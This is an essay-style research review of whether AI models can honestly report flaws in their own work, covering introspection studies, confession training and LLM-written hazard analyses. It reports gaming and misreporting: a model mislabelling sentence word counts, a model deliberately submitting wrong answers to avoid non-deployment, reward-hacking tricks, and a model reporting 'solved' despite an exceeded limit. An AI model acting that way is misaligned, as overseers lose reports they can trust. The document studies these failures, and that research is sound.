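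Unfaithful explanations are a practical problem even for designs like this. A model that gives reasons for a design it has already chosen will probably favour facts that support it, as the model did when it described Messi as a basketball player. Asking for reasons is therefore a poor way to find faults. Telling the model to look for bugs, as Kaddour and colleagues did with the OpenLibrary patch, can work better.

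### A flood wall whose height hides an assumption

The argument is stronger when a choice rests on an assumption that the finished design doesn't show. Suppose a town asks a model to design a flood wall, and it specifies a height of 4.2 metres. It explains that the highest recorded flood was 3.7 metres and that it added a half-metre margin. In fact, it chose 4.2 metres because walls in similar towns are often about that high, and it never checked that height against this river.

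An engineer can work out from the drawings that water above 4.2 metres will flow over the wall, and how much pressure would push it over. But the drawings can't show how often the river gets that high. If the yearly chance is 1 in *N* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood over the wall in 50 years is

1 − (1 − 1/*N*)⁵⁰

This is 22 per cent if *N* is 200 and 92 per cent if *N* is 20, though the wall is identical in both cases. The model's real reason would show the town that nobody has checked which case applies, while the invented reason suggests that someone has. A model that has lost track of its own assumption also can't warn the town that this river may differ from others.

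Even here, a hydrologist with the river's records could estimate the odds without asking the model. The second premise is therefore still too strong, but the designer's assumption may be the only clue if the town has no records or sees no reason to consult them. A false explanation can also lead people to look for a fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

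The same objection applies to assumptions about users. The user's sex or age may influence a model's choice of height for a grab rail without its explanation mentioning them, just as the patient's sex or age influenced Bürger and colleagues' model. The rail itself won't show what the model assumed about the user.

The town can test for a hidden assumption without relying on the model's explanation. It can submit the request again with a record flood of 5 metres, and then with no flood record. If the model keeps specifying about 4.2 metres, the record had little effect on the height. Planted-hint tests use the same logic. Each version needs several runs because the answers vary by chance. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations cost about one to two dollars each, and each one tries 5 to 15 edits of a prompt and samples repeated replies to every edit.

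## Whether a model has inside knowledge of its own work

A town that doubts its flood wall could question the model that designed it, or show the drawings to another model of similar ability. Questioning the designer is more useful only if it has information about the wall that the other model lacks after reading the same drawings. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person feels directly but a companion has to infer.

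A language model might have privileged access to its own work through its weights, which hold its particular mix of memories, errors and habits. Within a single conversation, it can also draw on its activations from the time of writing. These may contain things the model did not write down, such as a height it considered and dropped. A different model reading the same conversation will compute different activations.

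### Comparing a model with an outsider

To test for privileged access, researchers have two models predict the same facts about one of them. Suppose a model designs 100 brackets and correctly predicts whether each will hold in 80 cases. That looks like self-knowledge until another model also gets 80 right from the drawings, because then ordinary knowledge of plastics and walls is enough to explain the score. What matters is the difference:

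advantage = accuracy of the model about itself − accuracy of the other model about it

The comparison is fair only if the other model has the same evidence, the same training for the task and at least equal ability. Almost any model would seem to have inside knowledge of its own work if it were compared with a weak one.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than one a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Anyone who read the sentence could have guessed the same. The survey *Understanding AI from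 the Inside* (2026) adds that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

### Models that predict themselves better than others can

In other comparisons, the model itself did better. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* describes training GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict their own behaviour on hypothetical prompts. Each predicted its own behaviour better than other models could, even after the researchers deliberately changed that behaviour. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training, in tasks such as predicting the fifth word of an answer before writing any of it.

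*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the possibility that a model may manage this by silently working out its answer and reporting part of it. This would be privileged access, because another model's silent attempt would come out differently. But it would do little to help find faults, because a model that habitually leaves the size check out of its C code will also leave it out of its silent attempt.

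In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked harder questions about a model's workings. They trained two explainers, one a copy of Qwen3-8B and the other Llama-3.1-8B, on the same kind of examples. In one task, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A", and the explainers predicted whether the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. In another, the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity for "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainers predicted the effect on the next word. The table shows how often each prediction was exactly right.

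| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of a hint | Effect of overwriting activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that a hint would change its answer, although about half of the answers did change. So without training, the model could hardly use whatever inside access it had. Llama's 58.1 per cent roughly indicates how much an outsider can learn from examples of Qwen's behaviour. The other 25 points may come from inside access.

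Llama did better than Qwen at describing Llama's own features, which is evidence against Qwen simply being better at learning the task. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model the same size as Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar internals, and a model closely related to the designer might be as good a source of information as the designer itself.

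### Explanations from the author and from an outsider

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test that comes closer to the town's choice. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. An observer, which is another model, then predicts what the first model will decide about a patient who differs in one or two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

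gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer that improves from 80 to 85 per cent has a gain of 0.25. Across 18 models, gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Mayne and colleagues also gave observers explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less than the original model's own explanation, even when the other models were stronger.

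This is good evidence that models know something about their own decisions. Still, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men when it could have swerved into four women. It explained that it would avoid active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

An explanation of a model's diagnosis can be accurate, and can help an observer predict the model's diagnosis of the next patient, without helping anyone find out whether either patient is ill.

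### Tests that an outsider can also pass

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that earlier researchers took as evidence of introspection. In one, the researchers record a model's activations as it reads short sentences and sort the sentences into two groups according to those activations. They then show the model some examples and have it predict the group of a new sentence. Models do this much better than chance, but simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues redrew the groups so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the score from always naming the larger group.

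A related experiment used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly the learned belief and the prompt's claim each figured in its own activations. Two models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 57 per cent for classifiers that saw only the two names, such as France and Rome.

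In the other kind of experiment, researchers add an artificial pattern to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. An outsider cannot see the change, so success requires inside access. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had often detected the real interventions, frequently reported an intervention in these trials too. They also failed to tell the two situations apart when given both as possible answers. The models may only be detecting that something is odd. An AI designer with that kind of access might detect a problem with its bracket but not know whether to check the heat or the wall.

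Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models can't introspect. They also require evidence that a model represents its own internal states as such, which is a stricter standard than the town needs. The town only needs the designer's answers to be better than an outsider's.

Studies disagree partly because they compare models with different outsiders. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) tested 21 open models with questions about grammar and word prediction and found no privileged access. But it compared each model with another that had nearly identical knowledge, and Li and colleagues' models did not clearly outperform closely related models either.

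Models are bad at describing their own tendencies in general terms. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct answers about how they would behave correlated with their real behaviour at only 0.04. The correlation was 0.16 when the question was about AI assistants in general. If an AI designer says it usually checks for heat, that is probably very weak evidence that it does.

### Whether the model knows that its answer is right

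The inside knowledge most useful to someone relying on a design would be whether the work is correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and it was right 77.6 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same task, was right 78.2 per cent of the time. Both figures are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78 per cent of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked as well. The stronger evidence is that Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did when both models could read them. Qwen's greater knowledge of the material mattered more than Llama's having written the answers.

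In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's activations on a question whether it would answer correctly. They also trained probes to predict the same model's success from the activations of a different model that had read the same question. They scored the predictions by AUROC, on which a predictor that always expects success gets only 0.5. On the full sets of questions, the probes that used the other model's activations did about as well as those that used the model's own in mathematics and, for two of the three models, on factual questions.

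Agreement between the models could have hidden a real difference. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted when Gemma would be right would therefore also predict correctly for Llama about 80 per cent of the time, without any information about Llama. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

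On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success on the factual ones better than the other models' activations did. The advantage was small, about 5 per cent of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. There was no advantage in mathematics, probably because remembering a fact depends on what a particular model retained from its training, whereas a long calculation is hard for every model.

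Ashuach and colleagues did not test code or engineering, and most of their models were small. Design work probably involves both recall and calculation. To design the plastic bracket, a model has to recall the temperature at which the plastic starts to creep, and its activations may contain some sign that the memory is unreliable. It also has to calculate the force on the screws, and a second model should be just as good at spotting a mistake in that calculation. Even for the unreliable memory, a probe shows only that researchers can read the sign, and the model itself may be unable to report it.

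### The author as reviewer

If a model had much inside knowledge of its mistakes, it should be unusually good at reviewing its own work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the results depended more on ability than on which model wrote the code. GPT-5.5's first drafts solved 71.6 per cent of a set of programming problems. Its own review raised this to 84.5 per cent, and a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised it to 89.7. Claude's drafts solved 91.4 per cent. Its own review left this unchanged, and GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8. Claude was the better programmer and the better reviewer of both models' drafts. This difference in ability could still hide a small advantage for models reviewing their own work.

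An outside reviewer can be useful even if it is no better than the author at finding errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews of 30 programs and documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in overall performance, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7 per cent of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may be due to GPT-5.4's ability. Song could not fully verify the records of Claude's reviews. Planted errors are also a poor test of inside knowledge, because Claude did not make them while writing.

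### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

A designer may also know about a flaw and not report it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method aimed at this problem, which OpenAI tried on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, which lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the admission.

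The judge doesn't have to be impossible to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, imagine a programming task so hard that a real solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. The trick pays better. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time. But an honest model can point to the trick in its code, which is easy to check. If the judge accepts an honest confession with probability *q*, honesty pays better whenever

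*q* > 0.5

In one of OpenAI's examples, a model was asked to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted. In the English version that OpenAI published, the third sentence is labeled 12 but has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had described the sport as requested but had not kept to the word counts.

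During this training, a weaker model that was bad at counting scored both the letters and the confessions. As training went on, the labels misled this judge more often, so it became less accurate at spotting letters that broke the rule. The confessions meanwhile became more accurate, and by the end the model being trained admitted nearly 100 per cent of its failures.

OpenAI also ran a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of failures it did not confess therefore depends on how often it failed. If it had broken its instructions in half of its answers, it would have left 8.8 per cent of those failures unconfessed. If it had broken them in only a tenth, the figure would have been 44 per cent.

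Nearly all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that the model was more likely to miss a failure that came from confusion than an intentional one. A model can also admit a failure without giving the motive. In a later test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below that score.

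Models trained to be candid about one subject can become candid about another. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives.

### Being honest about a flaw and knowing about it

With the word counts, the model already had the information, and training made it more willing to report it. It could not report a mistake it had not noticed. A designer that doesn't know that plastic creeps, or slowly deforms under load, will list "holds 20 kilograms" among its instructions and honestly mark it as met.

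This kind of training looks well suited to some of the failures in earlier experiments. Opus 5 wrote that a load was beyond the beam's limit and still reported "solved", so a reward for honest reporting might well have changed the status. The training seems less likely to have helped with the OpenLibrary patch, because the agent that wrote it probably expected the new identifier to appear in the search results and would have repeated that belief in an honest confession.

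The boundary is not always so clear, because writing a confession also makes the model review its work. It has to go through its instructions one at a time, and it may notice a flaw that it missed while doing the work, as coding models often do. The request has then led the model to work out something new, but only because it already had the knowledge to recognise the flaw.

Models can also use information they cannot put into words. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model to choose products for fictional characters. Each character cared about five features, such as a washing machine's noise and price. The researchers set how much each feature mattered at random, so the model could not infer it from common sense. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each feature mattered to a character.

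| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Between the model's choices and the character's real preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Between the model's reports and its own choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe the preferences behind its choices, and its reports improved although nobody had trained it to give them. Atkinson and colleagues found that the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network, where they suspect the parts of the model that produce reports could access them. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose almost as well but did not learn to report accurately. So when a model fails to mention a flaw, the relevant information may still be in the network, and further training may bring it out, unless the flaw depends on a fact about plastics that the model never learned.

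Confessions do not yet show that a model can report on its own work more accurately than an outsider could. An outsider could also count the words in the chef's letter, for example. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on its activations from the original work, but they leave open whether its reports are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. If they were equally accurate for both, the model would be working as an ordinary reviewer.

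The report's fixed form also limits what confessions can reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that confessions may miss "unknown-unknowns", because a model can honestly answer every question in the report when the important question is missing. The report covers implicit instructions, so the model that designed the bracket might list safety in ordinary use as one of them, but it would still have to think of the radiator without being asked.

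## Hazard analyses written by language models

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for the ways a system can cause harm, rather than waiting for someone to think of them. The analyst answers a fixed series of questions about every part or every command. Language models can now write these analyses too, and several research groups have compared them with analyses written by engineers.

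The two main methods are easiest to follow on a small system, such as an infusion pump, which pushes a drug from a bag through a tube into a patient's vein. A motor squeezes the tube, a sensor detects air bubbles, and a controller runs the motor at the rate a nurse typed in.

### Two ways to search a pump for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through the pump part by part, asking how each part can fail, what would cause the failure and what it would do to the patient. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 1949 US military standard and describes its spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare.

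Many versions score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it occurs (O) and for how hard it is to detect (D). Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the patient | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | stops, and an alarm sounds | painkiller arrives late | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Keypad | the "5" key registers twice | drug flows at 55 ml an hour instead of 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
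| Air sensor | always reports "no air" | a bubble can reach the vein | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

These scores are illustrative. The broken sensor is rarer than a stopped motor but gets four times the priority, mostly because nobody would notice it.

FMEA is weaker where no part fails. Suppose a nurse hangs a new bag in which the drug is five times as concentrated, and the pump carries on at the old rate. Every part works, and the patient gets five times the dose. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for this kind of hazard by examining commands instead of parts. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of what controls what, and then asks how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four possibilities. For the controller's command to run the motor, they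 might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The motor stays off after a bag change, leaving the patient in pain |
| The controller gives it | The motor runs at the old rate with a stronger drug in the bag |
| It comes at the wrong time | The motor starts before the nurse has cleared air from the tube |
| It lasts too long or too short a time | The motor keeps running after the full dose |

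The last step is to ask how each of these could happen. This pump can't detect that someone has changed the bag, so the designer might make it stop and prompt for the concentration whenever the bag holder opens.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 associated scenarios. The amount of work explains much of the appeal of having a model write them.

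### How models' analyses compare with engineers'

The largest comparison, which also tests the newest models, comes from the car industry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 cases that certified engineers had worked through on industrial projects. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody requested, while the speed, road layout, weather and people nearby vary. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had to describe what would happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger.

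The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, scoring between 0.96 and 1.00 when the prompt contained three worked examples. No model scored above 0.20 on the chain of events that leads from the malfunction to harm in that situation. A language model scored each answer against the engineers' text, so it may have marked down valid chains that the engineers had not chosen. But its scores closely tracked certified engineers' ratings on a sample of 180 answers.

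The risk ratings were poor too. A standard table converts them into a safety level, and the best model scored 0.26 out of 1 for getting the level right, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The most dangerous kind of error is rating a case as needing no special safety level when it does need one. The models made this error in 14.9 per cent of the cases that needed a special level, and having them write out their reasoning first raised the rate to 41.0 per cent. Disagreement among experts probably explains little of the models' poor results, since two engineers who checked each case agreed about 90 per cent of the time, although checking an existing rating makes agreement easier.

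In a hospital study, models erred in the other direction. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models, among them ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to try to add to two earlier expert FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans radiotherapy. Physicists and engineers prompted the models and reviewed the 190 failure modes they suggested, discarding 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The models gave the 79 new failure modes that remained an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts gave them 36.

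Those 79 are good evidence that models can add to experts' work, although experts steered the prompting. Because the team was looking for additions, the study doesn't measure how many known failures the models would have missed.

Success rates depend heavily on how people mark the answers. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes, a published example from the *STPA Handbook* that may have been in its training data. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of its 50 accident scenarios (98 per cent) correct and useful. But 22 of those 49 concerned hazards from other systems, which the prompt had listed alongside the aircraft's own. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The researchers defend these scenarios by saying that STPA allows a scenario to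 lead directly to a hazard. But scenarios about other systems don't help an engineer learn how wheel brakes fail, so the 98 per cent success rate is far too high.

A model can correctly describe how parts fail and still get wrong how the failures combine. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) had GPT-4 build fault trees, which trace an unwanted event down to the combinations of faults that cause it. In one example, an aircraft cabin needs both air-conditioning packs, so losing either one causes the failure and the tree should join the two faults with OR. GPT-4 described the arrangement correctly but joined the faults with AND, as if both packs had to fail.

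The difference is large. If each pack independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the correct tree gives

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent

while GPT-4's tree gives 0.01², or 0.01 per cent. It made the opposite mistake with a pair of gas sensors, and its analysis of an aircraft's wheel brakes left out the emergency backup. Clegg and colleagues typically needed five to ten further prompts to get an acceptable tree, and most of their research group still preferred this to drawing one by hand. A user who doesn't already know the right answer can't correct the model in this way.

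Other studies of models from that period reached mixed conclusions. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to consider the system as a whole when they worked alone. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* found ChatGPT's STPA of an automatic emergency brake unreliable without human help, but concluded that ChatGPT might outperform experts with a carefully designed procedure.

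In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran an STPA tool that uses a language model on an infusion pump, an emergency brake and a drone's landing system. Their software creates an entry for every combination of command and type of unsafe control action, so the model can't skip one. Yet GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. One reason is that the software enumerates only the commands in the control diagram, which the model draws. Tetteh and colleagues did not compare the lists with an engineer's, so the extra 138 could be padding or hazards that GPT-4o missed.

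None of these groups had a model analyse a design it had invented. People had designed the brakes, the pump and the planning software. Most of the models are also old now, and newer ones may well do better, as they did on beams and disks.

### Failures of any pump and failures of this one

A language model can write much of the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for an infusion pump without any information about that pump's design. Blocked tubes, air bubbles, flat batteries and mistyped rates are generic failure modes, and a model can list them from what people have written about infusion pumps. The list is still useful, since a familiar fault can harm a patient as badly as a new one.

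Suppose a designer saves money by leaving out the flow sensor and estimating flow from the motor's current. In a cold room the tube is stiffer, so the motor needs more current to squeeze it. The controller treats the extra current as extra flow and slows the motor, so the patient gets too little of the drug. A general article on pumps is unlikely to mention this failure, because it depends on a choice particular to this design. An analyst has to derive it from how the pump works.

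People also find this hard. Younus and colleagues report that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) becomes speculative for new technologies with no history of failures, and that it often misses unexpected interactions between components even in mature technologies.

Suppose a complete FMEA of the cheaper pump has 40 entries, 36 that apply to any infusion pump and 4 that arise because this one estimates the flow. A model that recites the 36 finds 90 per cent of the failure modes, but none of those specific to this pump. Its list will be nearly as long as an expert's and use much the same vocabulary, so length and fluency don't show whether the model has worked anything out.

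In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and three other models analyse a piping diagram using HAZOP, a method for working out what happens if, say, a flow is too high, too low or reversed. All four worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 would be valid at those rates.

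*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) covers systems-engineering documents in general, not just hazard analyses. With careful prompting, the models produced documents that a text-comparison program couldn't distinguish from an expert's. On close reading, Topcu and colleagues found numbers with no basis, requirements the models had set too early, and needless detail.

Wu and colleagues' results fit the same pattern. The description of each case already mentions the car's occupants and the traffic nearby, so a model can identify the people at risk with little reasoning. The models did badly at working out the chain of events, which they had to infer from the speeds, the road and the positions of the vehicles. The best finds in the radiotherapy study were also fairly generic. The three new failure modes that experts ranked highest all involved gaps in responsibility.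 In two of them, staff assume that the software or a colleague has already done a check. In the third, nobody has the job of checking the outlines that the software draws on the scan. Such gaps are still worth knowing about, but they could arise with almost any automated tool.

A better test is to change the design and see whether the analysis changes with it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes such a test for people who make safety decisions about AI systems. An expert secretly prepares several changes to the system, then asks the candidate how each would alter the hazards. The candidate must also find two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are.

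The first of these would suit an AI that designs pumps. If the tester puts a flow sensor back, the analysis should drop the cold-room failure and add faults in the sensor. A model that only recites hazards will produce nearly the same list with or without the sensor.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a review of the pump finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on how many designs have flaws to begin with and how many of the flawed ones a review catches. Take 1,000 designs, of which 20 per cent are flawed, and a review that catches 80 per cent of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms. It stops 160 of the 200 flawed designs and passes the other 40, along with 800 sound ones. The share of passed designs that are still flawed is

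40 / (800 + 40) = 4.8 per cent

A second review that misses the same flaws as the first passes all 40 remaining flawed designs, so the figure stays at 4.8 per cent. A review that is equally good but independent catches 32 of them, which leaves 8 flawed designs among 808, or 1.0 per cent.

Asking the same model again may give a result between these two, because its answers vary by chance. Suppose 150 of the 200 flaws are generic and 50 are specific to their designs, and a review catches each generic flaw with probability 0.98 and each specific one with probability 0.26. The review still catches 160 flaws on average, but the 40 it misses consist of about 3 generic flaws and 37 specific ones. A second review will again miss about three quarters of the 37.

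| Second review | Flawed designs that pass both | Share of passed designs |
|---|---|---|
| Same blind spots | 40 | 4.8% |
| New attempt, same flaws hard to find | 27 | 3.3% |
| Independent | 8 | 1.0% |

*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports a similar limit when models were queried repeatedly on an STPA task. The share of the correct items that the models recovered rose quickly over the first few queries, then levelled off at about 92 per cent. Further queries mostly added wrong items.

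The designer can share blind spots with the reviewer too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* writes *b* for the probability that the designer introduces a flaw in a given situation, and *t* for the probability that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

P = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

If the designer and reviewer erred independently, only the first term would remain. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss mistakes in the same situations where the designer tends to make them. To measure this overlap, a tester can divide the reviewer's miss rate on flaws in the designer's work by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is independent of the designer.

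This matters to any team that tests a reviewer on planted flaws. If the reviewer misses 20 per cent of those but 60 per cent of the designer's own, the ratio between the two miss rates is 3. With 200 flawed designs and 800 sound ones that all pass, the team will expect 4.8 per cent of passed designs to be flawed (40 of 840), but the true figure is 13 per cent (120 of 920).

### How far models share their errors

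Giving the second review to a different model may not make it independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

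Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because when one wrong option looks more plausible than the others, models that answer incorrectly will tend to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this when comparing two models by using the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match anyway.

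Studies of independently written programs provide evidence closer to design. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write software to the same missile-defence specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents built on models from several developers. Forty-eight programs passed a screening test of 200 cases and then ran on a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read regardless of its model.

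Combining the programs still helped. Single programs averaged 387 failures in the million cases, while groups of three deciding by majority vote averaged 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But if the failures had been independent, a group would have averaged less than one. This result falls between the two extremes in the arithmetic above, as did the result when Claude and GPT-5.4 together found more planted errors than two reviews by Claude.

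Human engineers have different experience to draw on, but they may lose some of their independence if they read the model's list first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that they will then spend most of their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and will doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. The paper's estimate that checking takes 60 to 70 per cent of their effort is a guess informed by research on automation, not a measurement. One remedy is for the engineers and the model to work separately and combine their lists afterwards.

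### Evidence from simulations and tests

The best reply to these doubts is that a designer can simulate the pump, or have someone build and test it, instead of relying on what it remembers. The results give the designer and the reviewer new evidence, which can expose a flaw they would both have overlooked.

Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how much broad testing can add. A program with the average failure rate would pass all 200 random cases in the screening test about 93 per cent of the time, so that test revealed little about rare faults. The million cases exposed them without anyone having to guess where they were, but this required a reference program that gave the right answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes a 2025 competition in which systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software.

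A kitchen scale could serve as the reference for the pump. A tester weighs the fluid that comes out in an hour and compares it with the rate on the display. Doing this at 5 °C would reveal the cold-room failure even if the tester had no idea what caused it. A simulation would reveal it only if it included how temperature affects the tube, and a designer that thinks to include this has nearly found the hazard already.

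Software that proves a program correct has a similar limit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that such tools don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but can't catch an error in the specification. If the specification requires accurate flow only at 20 °C, a pump that underdoses at 5 °C meets it. The designer also needs fresh tests at the end, because revising a design until it passes a simulation favours designs that pass because of the simulation's errors, as with the optimiser's curse. The designer must then act on the results. Opus 5 often failed to do so when its own code printed a limit below the requested load.

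A long generic list is more useful as a source of tests than as evidence of safety. A tester can turn an entry such as "air in the tube" into an experiment, and if the entry is mistaken, only that experiment is wasted. The tester can also look for unlisted failures by varying the temperature, the height of the bag and the battery charge at random, and weighing the fluid each time. This can find harmful combinations of conditions, but only among those the tester chose to vary.
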